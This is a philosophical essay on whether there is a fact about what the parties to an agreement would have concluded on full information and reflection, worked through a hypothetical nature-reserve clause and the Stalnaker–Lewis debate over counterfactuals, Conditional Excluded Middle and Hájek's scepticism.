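# Is there a fact about what the parties to an agreement would have concluded on full information and reflection?

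## What does an agreement ask when it defers to what its parties would have concluded?

Under a reflection clause, an undefined word in an agreement means whatever the parties would have decided it means if they had known everything relevant and had time to reflect. Lawyers have long used milder versions of this idea. It raises a philosophical difficulty, because the parties never did reflect in this way, and it is far from obvious that there is a fact about what they would have concluded if they had.

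Suppose two landowners named Hesketh and Dacosta own an island together, and agree in 1890 to set aside its northern third as a reserve to be kept free of suffering. The agreement binds everyone who holds the land after them. It defines "suffering" as whatever Hesketh and Dacosta would have concluded it means if they had been fully informed and had reflected on it. Hesketh, who bred cattle, usually meant bodily pain when she talked about suffering, while Dacosta, a prison doctor, talked more about dread and confinement.

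A century and a half later, a kind of organism nobody had foreseen appears in the reserve's tidal pools. It is a flat mat with no nerves. It pulls away from damage, gives up food to escape a blade, and behaves differently for days after an injury. A company wants to harvest it. Biologists agree on the mat's behavior and chemistry, but the reserve's trustees cannot agree on whether any of its states are suffering. The clause requires the trustees to ask what Hesketh and Dacosta would have concluded.

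### Why not define the word?

The obvious alternative was a definition, but definitions are subject to what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) explains that a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the thing determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new sort of radiation, and a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. "Mother" is a less fanciful example. For most of history, the same woman normally produced the egg, carried the child and reared it. Once technology separated these roles, the word's established use didn't determine which woman was the mother.

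Drafters can address ordinary vagueness in advance by stipulation, but not open texture. If "tall" is too vague, they can stipulate a height, such as the 1.835 metres Shapiro and Roberts offer. They can't do this for open texture because nobody yet knows which cases a term will leave unsettled.

If Hesketh and Dacosta had defined suffering as activity in an animal's pain nerves, the trustees could conclude that the mat does not suffer. But that answer would result from what people in 1890 happened to know, and would not reflect any view that either party held about creatures without nerves. A looser definition, such as "an unpleasant state of a living thing", would not help the trustees, because they dispute whether the mat's states are unpleasant.

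Shapiro and Roberts point out that speakers can easily deal with an unexpected case when it turns up. They can decide it one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". But for a perpetual agreement, each of these remedies leaves the decision to whoever is alive at the time, and some of those people want to harvest the mat.

Courts sometimes accept that consequence. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of the San Juan river, over which Nicaragua is sovereign, for the purposes of commerce. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 "commerce" meant trade in goods, so that the right did not cover boats carrying tourists. In the International Court of Justice's *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009) the judges rejected this. Parties who use a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration must know that its meaning is likely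 to change, they reasoned, and a court should presume as a general rule that the parties intended the meaning to evolve. Present meaning therefore governs, and paying passengers count. (The same court had kept to the original meaning in other disputes, including one over the words for a river's main channel in an agreement of 1890.)

An evolving meaning is much easier to apply than a reflection clause, because anyone can observe how people now use a word. But it makes the reserve's protection depend on how later speakers use that word. If people come to speak of suffering only in creatures with nerves, perhaps because they find it convenient to harvest the rest, the reserve will protect fewer creatures. A reflection clause suits drafters who want later knowledge to count but don't want later people's values to replace their own.

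Deferring to a hypothetical judgment is an old device. In *Book 5* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that where a general law fails to fit a case, the right correction is "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". The Maine Legislature's *Modification or termination because of unanticipated circumstances* lets a court rewrite a trust when something happens that its creator did not anticipate, and requires the court to follow the creator's "probable intention" as far as practicable. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for artificial intelligence is similar but much more ambitious. As *Position* (2026) describes it, the target is what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united.

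These devices differ in how far they idealize the real people. Charny (1991), in *Hypothetical Bargains*, studies how courts fill gaps in contracts by asking what the parties would have agreed to, and sorts the possible tests by generality and idealization. Generality is whether a court asks about this worker and this firm or about workers and firms of their type. Idealization is how much more rational or better informed the court imagines the bargainers to be than the real ones. A reflection clause is at one extreme, because it concerns these particular parties and idealizes them heavily. The Maine rule also concerns a particular person, but it needs little idealization beyond telling that person the news. A trust creator's letters and habits are therefore fairly direct evidence for a Maine judge. Hesketh's letters are less direct evidence of what she would have concluded under the reflection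 clause, because she knew vastly less when she wrote them than the clause supposes.

Charny also asks why a hypothetical agreement should bind anyone. That worry is weaker against a reflection clause than against a court's gap-filling, because Hesketh and Dacosta actually agreed to the hypothetical test. But they may not have noticed how much the test leaves open.

### The conditional inside the clause

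Applied to the mat, the clause sends the trustees to a sentence like this one:

> If Hesketh and Dacosta had been fully informed and had reflected, they would have concluded that the mat suffers.

Philosophers call such a sentence a counterfactual, a conditional that says "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". Here the antecedent, A, is the parties' informed reflection, and the consequent, C, is their concluding that the mat suffers. *Counterfactual reasoning (philosophical aspects)* notes that a speaker who uses a counterfactual typically believes the antecedent is false but supposes it is true. The trustees are in that position because both parties died before anyone had seen the mat.

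A counterfactual differs from a conditional about what actually happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a standard pair of examples. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, given that somebody killed him. As far as anyone knows, Oswald acted alone, and so "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false. Similarly, a diary in which Hesketh gave her verdict on jellyfish would settle what she did conclude about jellyfish, but it would only be evidence, possibly weak, of what she would have concluded about the mat.

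Philosophers usually explain what makes a counterfactual true in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. In others, Hesketh and Dacosta receive a full account of the mat and think it over. These worlds differ in when the two do so, for how long, and in what company. On the best-known theories, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the closest worlds where its antecedent holds, meaning those that are otherwise most like the actual world.

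The antecedent of a reflection clause has two parts, full information and reflection. Full information means knowing, and vividly grasping, every fact that bears on a judgment. Knowing is not enough, because a person can recite that the mat stays altered for days after an injury without taking in what that amounts to. Reflection means testing one's judgments against cases and against each other, and giving up those that fail. If there is a plain fact about whether the mat suffers, full information presumably includes it, and the parties' conclusion would repeat it. The clause matters most when all the facts about the mat are known and people can still reasonably differ over whether to call its states suffering, because the parties' conclusion then depends on reflection.

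### An unknown answer and a missing one

If trustees search for what the parties would have concluded and fail to find it, that doesn't show that there is no answer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same distinction about questions of law. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, and a dispute over whether a contract is sacrilegious merely because the parties signed it on a Sunday. Very few of the legislators had that question in mind when they voted. Dworkin says the right answer may be uncertain, just as it is uncertain whether Richard III murdered the princes, but the uncertainty doesn't imply in either case that no right answer exists. He thought the question about the Sunday contract might well have one.

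An answer is unknown when the sentence in question is either true or false but nobody can tell which. It is indeterminate when the sentence is neither determinately true nor determinately false. This is different from a question that leaves out a category. "Is Tom a young man or an old man?" may have no right answer because Tom is middle-aged, and adding middle age as an option fixes the problem. But if Tom is right on the border of middle age, there may be nothing that makes either answer to "Is Tom middle-aged or not?" correct, even though the question leaves out no category.

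Dworkin mentions another example that some philosophers have used, in which Charles has died without ever facing danger. On the view Dworkin reports, it would be wrong to say either that Charles was brave or that he wasn't, since no evidence could bear on the matter. The example is uncomfortably close to the reserve, because Hesketh and Dacosta never faced the mat.

In his later writing on moral questions, Dworkin treated uncertainty as the default, so that anyone who asserts indeterminacy must argue for it. Tormin, in *A Reply to Ronald Dworkin's Critique of Moral Skepticism*, objects that this places a heavier burden of proof on those who deny that there is a right answer than on those who affirm it. The objection seems fair, at least in the case of the mat. The trustees commit themselves to very little by saying "We don't know what they would have concluded." But if they say "There is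 something they would have concluded, and we don't know what," they are making a claim about the world, which needs support just as much as its denial does.

### Four ways to be left without an answer

The trustees can fail to find an answer for at least four reasons, and more than one can apply at once. In each case they experience much the same thing, a disagreement that will not end, but what would help them differs a good deal.

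There may be an answer that nobody knows. Suppose Hesketh and Dacosta had privately agreed that a state is suffering if the creature will give something up to escape it. They never wrote this test down, but they would have held to it through any amount of argument. Given the test and the facts about the mat, they would have concluded that it suffers. The trustees would lack only evidence, which an old letter could supply. *Generative Gap Filling* describes an experiment on roughly this sort of ignorance. Researchers hid a term that the parties to a real contract had negotiated and asked people to predict it. Lay readers recovered the term about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance. The researchers could check each guess against the original contract, which no one can do for a guess about Hesketh and Dacosta.

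The trustees face a different problem if the clause does not specify which situation they are to imagine. W. V. O. Quine's example was Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War. It sounds right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his ruthlessness, but it can sound right to say that he would have used catapults if it is about his choice of weapons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Quine thought such pairs cast doubt on the whole project of a systematic theory of counterfactuals. Most philosophers have concluded only that context helps to select the situation under discussion.

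The reserve's trustees might imagine the two landowners in 1890, with complete information but their Victorian outlook intact. Or they might imagine them alive today, after absorbing everything that people have since come to think about animals. Charny finds the same choice in contract cases, where a judge can give the imagined bargainers only the information they had or all the information now available, and can keep their actual ways of thinking or substitute ideally rational ones. Suppose that the pair in 1890 would have said no, because they could not take seriously the idea of pain without nerves, and that the modern pair would have said yes. Each counterfactual, fully spelled out, then has a definite answer, but the clause as written has none unless something in the agreement or its background determines which situation to use. Further research into the parties' views on pain would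 not help. The drafters could have helped by saying more, but Charny observes that no text can completely specify how to interpret it, since the instructions would need interpreting too.

Even if the clause specifies the situation exactly (the farmhouse in 1890, a particular dossier, ninety days), the reflection might still have been able to go either way. Suppose Hesketh would have come round to favoring the mat if she had remembered a certain injured calf on the last evening, and whether she remembered it was a matter of chance. Her case is then like that of a fair coin that nobody tossed. If someone had tossed it, the chance of heads would have been one half, and it is hard to see what else about the coin could determine whether it would have landed heads.

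Philosophers disagree about such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stefánsson's view that a counterfactual can be true even though things might have gone otherwise, and that the possibility of a different outcome only prevents people from knowing it. On this view, the calf could be one more case in which there is an answer but the trustees can never know it. Kocurek holds that the possibility of a different outcome leaves the counterfactual unsettled, so there would be no settled answer for the trustees to know.

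The remaining possibility is that the antecedent is impossible. Nobody in 1890 could in practice have obtained a dossier on an organism that had yet to appear, but somebody does in some possible world, so that antecedent is only far-fetched. Having full information may be impossible. If grasping every relevant fact includes grasping what it is like, if it is like anything, to be the mat, and no one could do this and still be Hesketh, then the clause has the same defect as the encyclopedia's example of what would have followed if Hobbes had squared the circle. On the standard theories, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is trivially true whatever its consequent. It would then be true both that the parties would have concluded that the mat suffers and that they would have concluded that it does not, and a letter from the attic would not help to decide between them. A drafter who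 foresaw the problem could have asked for less than full information, such as whatever the biologists of the day could teach a patient adult in a year.

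## How do the standard theories decide whether such a conditional is true?

Most philosophical work on counterfactuals starts from two theories, Robert Stalnaker's from 1968 and David Lewis's from 1973. On both, the conditional's truth depends only on the closest worlds where Hesketh and Dacosta reflect, but the theories differ over whether several worlds can tie for closest. This difference can determine whether the trustees should call their conditional false or neither true nor false.

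Stalnaker's theory uses a selection function, f, which takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns a single world, f(A, w) (Shaffer 2016, *What If Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*). "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true at w exactly when C is true at f(A, w). So the trustees need to know what the landowners conclude in the one selected world where they reflect with full information.

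On Lewis's theory, the counterfactual is true if some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. Usually this means that C holds in all of the closest worlds where A holds. Lewis chose the less direct, comparative wording because he doubted that there are always closest worlds.

Lewis imagined that a line one inch long had been longer. For any world where it is longer, there is another where the excess is smaller, and that world seems closer to ours, so no world is closest. Lewis therefore rejected the limit assumption, the assumption that if the antecedent is possible, there is always at least one closest world where it is true. He also rejected the uniqueness assumption, that there is never more than one. Stalnaker accepted both assumptions.

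The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* reports Stalnaker's reply that tiny differences in length don't usually count toward similarity. It also reports a stronger defense of the limit assumption, from John Pollock and Hans Herzberger. If Lewis is right about the line, then had it been longer than an inch, it would have been shorter than an inch and a half, an inch and a third, an inch and a quarter, and so on forever. Together these claims seem to imply that it would have been no longer than an inch, which is absurd. A clause about what the parties would have concluded "had they reflected for longer" could have the same problem if extra time counts against closeness. Naming a period, such as ninety days, avoids this problem, but there is no such simple fix for ties.

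### What makes one world closer than another

Lewis at first said little about how to judge similarity, and in 1975 Kit Fine found an awkward case. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would presumably have been a holocaust. But a world where the wiring fails and life goes on looks far more like the actual world than a world in ruins does. Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranking of what matters, which Rieger (2017) discusses in *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* In order of importance:

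1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts, however much people care about those facts.

On this ranking the holocaust world is closer. A wiring fault requires an extra violation of law and only makes later history roughly like the actual one, and rough similarity counts for almost nothing. A perfect match would count for more, but it would require a large violation to erase every trace of the button press.

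For the reserve, the ranking suggests that we hold history fixed until shortly before the reflection begins, allow whatever small departure starts the reflection, and then let events follow the laws of nature. Suppose that answering "the mat doesn't suffer" would have left the island's later history more like what actually happened. Under the fourth rule, that similarity gives a trustee little or no reason to conclude that the pair would have given that answer.

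The ranking is easier to apply to the pressed button than to a reflection clause, though. No small accident would have put a dossier on an unknown organism in a farmhouse in 1890. Keeping two Victorians alive until the mat appears would presumably take either a large violation of the laws of nature or a long stretch of altered history, and it isn't obvious how to choose between these under the rules.

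A further problem is what to hold fixed. Rieger takes an example from J. L. Mackie, who considered the claim that a wet match would not have lit if you had struck it. The claim is true if the closest world where you strike the match is one where it is still wet, but false if you are a careful person and the closest such world is one where you dry it first. Now suppose Hesketh was notoriously impatient. In the closest worlds where she reflects for ninety days, she may be just as impatient and make up her mind by the tenth day, or she may have the temperament to choose ninety days of reflection. She could easily reach different conclusions in the two cases.

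Lewis chose his ranking to fit counterfactuals that people already accept, and regarded it as a default that other contexts can override. He didn't expect it to settle questions like this. It is therefore of limited use to the trustees, because nobody has a firm prior judgment about what the landowners would have concluded.

Lewis also admitted that similarity is vague. He compared it to the claim that Seattle resembles San Francisco more than it resembles Los Angeles, which depends on how much one cares about climate, architecture or politics. He thought that many counterfactuals have the same truth value on every permissible weighting of such factors, but conceded that some are too vague for serious use. Rieger argues that the weightings reflect local human interests and that counterfactuals are therefore unsuitable for describing a mind-independent world. This objection is more serious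 in physics than in the law of agreements, because the parties' interests are supposed to bear on what their own clause means. Rieger himself allows that this kind of analysis may be important in legal discussion.

### Adding to the antecedent

Suppose that in the closest worlds where the two trustees reflect, they conclude that the mat suffers. Then it is true that they would have concluded this if they had reflected. It can also be true that if they had reflected and a persuasive surgeon had come to stay, they would have concluded that the mat does not suffer. No surgeon visits in the closest worlds where they reflect, so the truth of this second conditional depends on more distant worlds, where the argument goes differently. Adding the further condition that the surgeon was drunk throughout might change the conclusion back.

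Philosophers call a series like this a Sobel sequence. It shows that antecedent strengthening fails for counterfactuals, so "if A and B, would C" does not follow from "if A, would C". This limits what trustees can learn when applying a reflection clause. It may be much easier to investigate what the pair would have concluded after reading the biologists' dossier than what they would have concluded on full information. But even if the trustees could establish the first, they couldn't infer the second from it.

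Sobel sequences sound worse in reverse. If a trustee has just said that a visiting surgeon would have talked the pair out of it, it is odd to add, "But if they had reflected, they would have concluded that it suffers." Kai von Fintel's theory explains this by saying that mentioning the surgeon changes which worlds the next counterfactual is about. Sennet and Fisher (2025), in *Sobel-esque Sequences and Felicity Judgments in Philosophy of Language*, argue that Lewis's theory can accommodate such judgments if one adds an account of when it is proper to assert something. At a hearing, a lawyer for the harvesting company could change what the trustees' sentence means by bringing up remote possibilities if von Fintel is right, but could only make the sentence harder to assert if Sennet and Fisher are.

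One restricted form of strengthening holds on both Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories. If B would have happened anyway, given A, then adding B to the antecedent changes nothing. For example, if the landowners would have sent for a vet anyway, the trustees can add the vet to the antecedent. Some evidence counts against even this restricted form. Combined with a restricted rule for chaining conditionals together, it is equivalent to a principle called Reciprocity: if A would bring B, B would bring A, and A would bring C, then B would bring C. *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals* (McHugh and Klochowicz 2024) reports an experiment in which half the participants judged in at least one scenario that Reciprocity fails. Anyone who agrees with them has to give up either restricted strengthening or restricted chaining, and both follow from the idea of ranking worlds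 by similarity.

### Two composers and a tie

W. V. O. Quine gave the standard example of a tie in 1950. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. Quine compared the claim that if the two composers had shared a nationality, Bizet would have been Italian, with the claim that if they had shared one, Verdi would have been French.

As Shaffer points out, worlds where both men are French or both are Italian are closer than worlds where both are Nigerian, but nothing seems to make either the French or the Italian worlds closer than the other. If the French and Italian worlds tie, both sentences are false on Lewis's theory, because neither consequent holds in all of the closest worlds.

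Stalnaker didn't want to say this, because he accepted Conditional Excluded Middle, the principle that either C would have been true if A had been, or not-C would have been. The principle holds if there is always exactly one closest world, since C is either true or false there. It can fail if several worlds tie for closest. Lewis gave it up but kept duality, the principle that "if A, might C" is true exactly when "if A, would not-C" is false.

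Each principle is attractive, but they are hard to accept together. Suppose that if someone had flipped a coin, it might have landed heads. By duality, it is false that the coin would not have landed heads. By Conditional Excluded Middle, it therefore would have landed heads. The same reasoning would show that whatever might have happened would have happened, which can't be right.

Stalnaker therefore rejected duality. On his view, "they might have concluded that it suffers" generally means that, for all the speaker knows, they would have concluded that it suffers. He handled ties with supervaluation, notably in a 1981 defense of Conditional Excluded Middle. On this approach, our standards of similarity leave more than one admissible selection function, each of which breaks the tie differently. A counterfactual is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and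 otherwise neither. The two sentences about the composers are therefore both indeterminate.

Shaffer thinks the example has a simpler explanation, based on what it is reasonable to accept. Supposing that both men were Italian would disturb our other beliefs about as much as supposing that both were French, so we have no more reason to accept one of Quine's sentences than the other. This explains our hesitation without treating the sentences as indeterminate.

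### Four worlds for Hesketh and Dacosta

Suppose that exactly four worlds tie for closest among those where the landowners reflect. The farmhouse, the dossier and the ninety days are the same in each. In three, Hesketh happens to remember the injured calf, and the pair conclude that the mat suffers. In the fourth she doesn't, and they conclude that the mat does not suffer.

On Lewis's theory, it is false that the parties would have concluded that the mat suffers, because no world where they conclude this is closer than the fourth world. It is also false that they would have concluded that it does not suffer. A trustee who asks only whether they would have concluded that the mat suffers will get the answer "no", and should not take this to mean that they would have concluded that it does not.

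On Stalnaker's theory, there are four ways to break the tie. The claim that the parties would have concluded that the mat suffers is true on three of them and false on the fourth, so it is neither true nor false. The opposite claim is true on one and false on three, so it is also neither true nor false. But one of the two claims is true on each way of breaking the tie, so "either they would have concluded that it suffers, or they would have concluded that it does not" is true on all four, and is therefore true.

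| Had they reflected... | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| they would have concluded that it suffers | False | Neither |
| they would have concluded that it does not | False | Neither |
| either they would have concluded that it suffers, or they would have concluded that it does not | False | True |
| they would have reached one conclusion or the other | True | True |

The last two rows differ in where the "or" falls. In the last row, it is inside the consequent, so the sentence is true as long as each of the four worlds contains some verdict. In the row above, it joins two complete counterfactuals. Lewis requires one of them to be true on its own, but Stalnaker does not. His supervaluation allows an "either-or" sentence to be true when neither half is, which is its oddest feature.

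The three-to-one majority makes no difference on either theory, and it would make none if ninety-nine worlds out of a hundred favored the mat. Whether trustees may act on such a majority is a separate question from whether the conditional is true.

Conditional Excluded Middle guarantees only that the landowners either would have concluded that the mat suffers or would not have concluded this. The second alternative covers the case where they are still arguing on the ninetieth day, so the principle does not guarantee a verdict. If they are still arguing then in the fourth world, the third row of the table changes from true to neither on Stalnaker's theory. If they are still arguing in all four worlds, both verdict claims are false even on Stalnaker's theory, and it is determinately true that the landowners would have reached no conclusion. Somebody who thinks that a reflection clause always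 has an answer therefore also has to show that the reflection would have ended in a verdict.

### Is Conditional Excluded Middle true?

The linguistic case for the principle is strong. Even Lewis admitted that it sounds contradictory to deny both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been. "No one would have passed if they had goofed off" also seems to mean the same as "everyone would have failed if they had goofed off". Mandelkern (2018) notes in *Talking About Worlds* that Conditional Excluded Middle explains this equivalence. Duality would make the first sentence equivalent to "everyone might have failed if they had goofed off", which is much weaker. If a teacher had planned to flip a coin to decide whether each slacker passed, we would know that everyone might have failed, but not that no one would have passed.

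Mandelkern's main argument is about degrees of confidence. Mark holds a fair coin and doesn't flip it. Jack says that if Mark had flipped it, it would have landed heads, and Sue says that it might have landed tails. According to Mandelkern, most people give Jack's remark a 50% chance of being true and Sue's a chance near 100%. But if duality holds, exactly one of the two remarks is true, so the two chances should add up to 100%. By contrast, the chances people give to "would have landed heads" and "would have landed tails" always add up to 100%, as they should if one or the other must be true. People give each a half for a fair coin, two thirds and one third for a coin weighted two to one, and so on.

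A defender of Lewis could say that people are judging a different claim, that if Mark had flipped the coin, there would have been a 50% chance of heads. Mandelkern replies that people were asked how likely it is that what Jack said is true, and that it is strange to suppose they can't consider this question. The reply seems right. A trustee told about the four worlds would naturally be about 75% confident that the pair would have concluded that the mat suffers. On Lewis's theory, a trustee who knows that the worlds tie should have zero confidence in that claim.

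But the same confidence is also awkward for Stalnaker, because if the claim is certainly neither true nor false, it is unclear what the trustee is 75% confident of. Mandelkern observes that such judgments fit better with a view John Hawthorne has explored, on which one of the two counterfactuals is true but we can't know which.

Goodman, in *Consequences of conditional excluded middle*, adds an argument from professed ignorance. If someone asks how an unflipped coin would have landed, the natural reply is "I don't know", and this makes little sense unless there is something to know. (He also objects to Lewis's own route to rejecting the principle. Given plausible assumptions about chance in physics, Lewis's theory seems to make almost all ordinary counterfactuals false, a result that Alan Hájek accepts.)

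The case against Conditional Excluded Middle is mostly metaphysical, and Goodman supplies some of it. His example is a universe containing only two iron spheres, exactly alike, that orbit each other. The principle implies that each sphere either would have been the heavier one, if one had been heavier than the other, or would not have been. They couldn't both have been the heavier one, and they couldn't both have failed to be, so exactly one sphere has the property that it would have been the heavier, even though the two share every physical property. Goodman keeps the principle and concludes that physicalism is false, where physicalism is roughly the view that physical properties fix all the others in any world with laws like ours.

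Many philosophers will find that unacceptable. In *Illusions of Commutativity*, Todd, Rabern and Schwarz imagine a hundred identical, fair, indeterministic coins that nobody ever flips. If there is a fact about how each would have landed, then perhaps the first would have landed tails and the second heads, with nothing about the coins or anything else to explain the difference. They call such unexplained facts primitive counterfacts, borrowing a term from Stalnaker, and object that no one could discover them. If there are such facts in the reserve case, two Heskeths who were identical atom for atom and had identical dossiers could differ in what they would have concluded.

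Todd and colleagues also try to explain away the linguistic evidence for Conditional Excluded Middle. "No one here should leave" sounds like "everyone here should stay", so the same reasoning would imply that for any act, you either should do it or should refrain from it. But whether you eat pizza tonight may be entirely up to you. Similarly, "I don't think you should leave" sounds like "I think you should stay", but nobody infers that every two-year-old has an opinion on whether Homer existed. Todd and colleagues suggest that "would" creates the same kind of illusion. Their examples show that apparent equivalences can mislead, but they don't obviously explain why people's confidence in the two "would" claims adds up to 100%.

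Another difficulty comes from antecedents that contain "or". We normally take "if A or B, would C" to imply both "if A, would C" and "if B, would C". Cariani and Goldstein show in *Conditional Heresies* that, given elementary logic, combining this rule with Conditional Excluded Middle has implausible consequences. An example from Malte Willer, adapted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the conflict. An urn contains 90 gold coins, which win, and 10 silver coins and one plastic coin, which lose. If John were to draw a gold or silver coin, would he win? Under the rule for "or", it is false that he would win, because a silver coin loses, and false that he would lose, because a gold coin wins. But Conditional Excluded Middle requires one of these to be true. "Had they reflected" covers many ways of reflecting, and someone who hears it as "in whichever way they had reflected" is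 in effect applying the rule for "or". On that reading, the claim about the mat is false if there is even one world in which they reflect and conclude otherwise.

Supervaluation was meant to preserve Conditional Excluded Middle without primitive counterfacts. Todd and colleagues object that if either the coin would have landed heads or it would have landed tails, it seems to follow that one of these two claims is true, and then something must make it true. Stalnaker has to reject the step from the disjunction to the truth of one of the claims. But people who use supervaluation for ordinary vagueness have to reject the same step when they say that a borderline man is either bald or not bald. Goodman makes a similar comparison between the two principles of excluded middle, and it is a fair one. Stalnaker's combination seems the most defensible of these positions, but it is unlikely to help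 the trustees much, because they could accept every argument for Conditional Excluded Middle and still have no determinate verdict on the mat.

### What ordinary speakers say about mixed cases

If Lewis has described English correctly, people should call a "would" conditional false when its consequent is true in only some of the closest worlds where its antecedent is true. Marty, Romoli and Santorio (2020) tested this in *Counterfactuals and Undefinedness*, using lotteries in which only some of the tickets sold would win. People gave intermediate ratings to the claim that a particular ticket would win if somebody bought it. They rated the claim that none of the tickets would win if bought as low as plainly false sentences.

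The second result is a problem for Lewis. On his theory, it is false that any given ticket would win, since it might lose, and it follows that none of them would win. People should therefore have accepted the sentence. The results also seemed to count against von Fintel's theory, on which a counterfactual concerns all of the closest worlds but lacks a truth value when its consequent is true in only some of them. His supporters replied that people might treat a sentence without a truth value as true or false depending on what matters to them at the time, such as whether a ticket has any chance of winning.

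Ramotowska, Marty and colleagues controlled for this in *Counterfactuals (not) under discussion*. Their final sample was 87 native English speakers. Some read about an investor who only wanted a chance of winning, and others read about an investor who wanted to win every time. Participants first said whether the investor would enter a given lottery, to check that they had understood the investor's goal. For the mixed lottery, 90% of answers were "yes" for the first investor and 17% for the second. Participants then rated sentences beginning with "every", "none", "some" and "not every" on a slider from "completely false" to "completely true". They rated the "every" and "none" sentences about 77 points lower than the other two kinds, and the investor's goal had no significant effect.

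Ramotowska and colleagues (2025) published this work, along with a second experiment, in *Counterfactuals and quantificational force*. The new experiment had 94 participants after exclusions and used a four-player card game with two winning and two losing cards. Participants judged, on a scale from 0 to 99, what would have happened if the players had finished the round.

| Claim about the players | Lewis | Stalnaker | Mean ratings, by goal |
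|---|---|---|---|
| All would have won | False | False | 1.2 and 1.5 |
| None would have won | True | False | 0.9 and 3.3 |
| Some would have won | False | True | 97.2 and 96.1 |
| Not all would have won | True | True | 86.1 and 82.1 |

Stalnaker's theory matches all four rows and Lewis's matches two. The goal did affect ratings of plain plural sentences such as "the players won this round", so participants were evidently paying attention to it. That effect also weakens one of Todd and colleagues' comparisons, since they list plurals among the expressions that behave like "would". The experiment didn't test "should" or "think".

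These results are good evidence for Stalnaker's theory as an account of how people use "would". They are weaker evidence that people regard a single mixed case, like the one about the mat, as neither true nor false. Marty and colleagues' participants put such cases somewhere in the middle of the slider, but they might have given that same answer either because they thought there was no fact about whether the ticket would have won or because they thought there was a fact and the odds were about even.

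## Are most counterfactuals false, including those about reflection?

On both Lewis's theory and Stalnaker's, the trustees get a definite verdict if Hesketh and Dacosta reach the same conclusion in all of the closest worlds where they reflect. The philosopher Alan Hájek thinks such unanimity is very rare once we count every outcome that had some chance of happening. His *Most Counterfactuals are False* defends counterfactual scepticism, the view that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. He imagines a transcript of every counterfactual that anyone ever speaks or writes, and claims that the vast majority of them are false, including apparent platitudes such as "If I were to jump, I would come down."

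He reports that philosophers of language tend to assume something must be wrong with his arguments, while philosophers of science and metaphysicians tend to find them sound. The dispute matters in practice to the trustees, because if we can't truly say that someone who jumped would come down, we are unlikely to be able to truly say what two Victorians would have concluded about a mat with no nerves.

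### The coin that nobody tossed

Hájek begins with a coin that nobody ever tosses. He assumes that coin tosses are chancy, so nothing beforehand settles how one will land. He claims it is false that this coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it.

He borrows two stories from Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and somebody runs off with it before they can look. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails. Neither has any evidence, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the pair argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker found "little inclination to say that one of them must be right" in this case, and concluded that neither counterfactual is true unless some further fact makes it so.

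Hájek thinks both of them are wrong. He compares their argument about the coin with one over whether a bluish-green car is blue or green, which may have no determinate answer because the car is a borderline case. He thinks the coin argument is more confused. Someone who insists that the toss would have come out a particular way is denying that it is chancy, even though the example was meant to be of a chancy toss.

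The trustees are in the same position with the injured calf, if it was a matter of chance whether Hesketh would have remembered it. She never reflected. If she had, and the record of her verdict had burned, the trustees would be ignorant of something that happened, like the pair in the first story. On Hájek's view, a trustee who insists that she would have decided in the mat's favor makes Tweedledee's mistake, and one who insists on the opposite makes Tweedledum's.

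### Why a high chance is not enough

Many people will accept this about a fair coin but not about a heavily biased one. If the coin's chance of landing heads is 0.999999, they are inclined to say that it would have landed heads, on the principle that if something would have had a very high chance of happening, it would have happened.

Hájek objects by imagining 100 million tosses of this coin. By the principle, the first toss would have landed heads, and so would the second, and so on up to the last. He then applies agglomeration, the rule that if C would have been the case had A been the case, and D would have been too, then C and D would both have been the case had A been the case. This rule holds on Lewis's theory and on Stalnaker's. It follows that the coin would have landed heads every time. But the chance of that is 0.999999 to the power of 100 million, or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the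 expected number of tails is 100. The chance of at least one tail is therefore overwhelming, so the same principle also implies that the coin would not have landed heads every time, which contradicts the earlier result.

A stricter standard for "very high" doesn't help, because a more biased coin and a longer series of tosses produce the same contradiction. We have to give up either agglomeration or the principle about high chances, and Hájek gives up the principle.

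A lottery illustrates the point with less arithmetic. Each ticket in a large fair lottery is very likely to lose, so by the principle each ticket would lose if someone held the draw. By agglomeration, all the tickets would lose, yet one of them would win. Hájek extends this to jumping. We can divide a normal landing into so many exact ways of landing that each is less likely than some freak failure to land. If we dismiss the failure because it is improbable, we must also dismiss every exact landing, and then the jumper wouldn't land at all.

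The reserve's agreement defines suffering as whatever the parties would have concluded it means, but they could have settled on any of a great many definitions, much as any of a great many tickets could win a lottery. Suppose there are a thousand possible definitions, all equally likely, and 990 of them cover the mat. The chance that the parties would have chosen a definition that covers the mat is then 99%, but the chance that they would have chosen any particular definition is one in a thousand. The clause is therefore much more useful to trustees who only want a verdict on the mat than to trustees who want a definition they can apply to the next creature, even though it is worded as if it would supply a definition.

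### What they might have concluded instead

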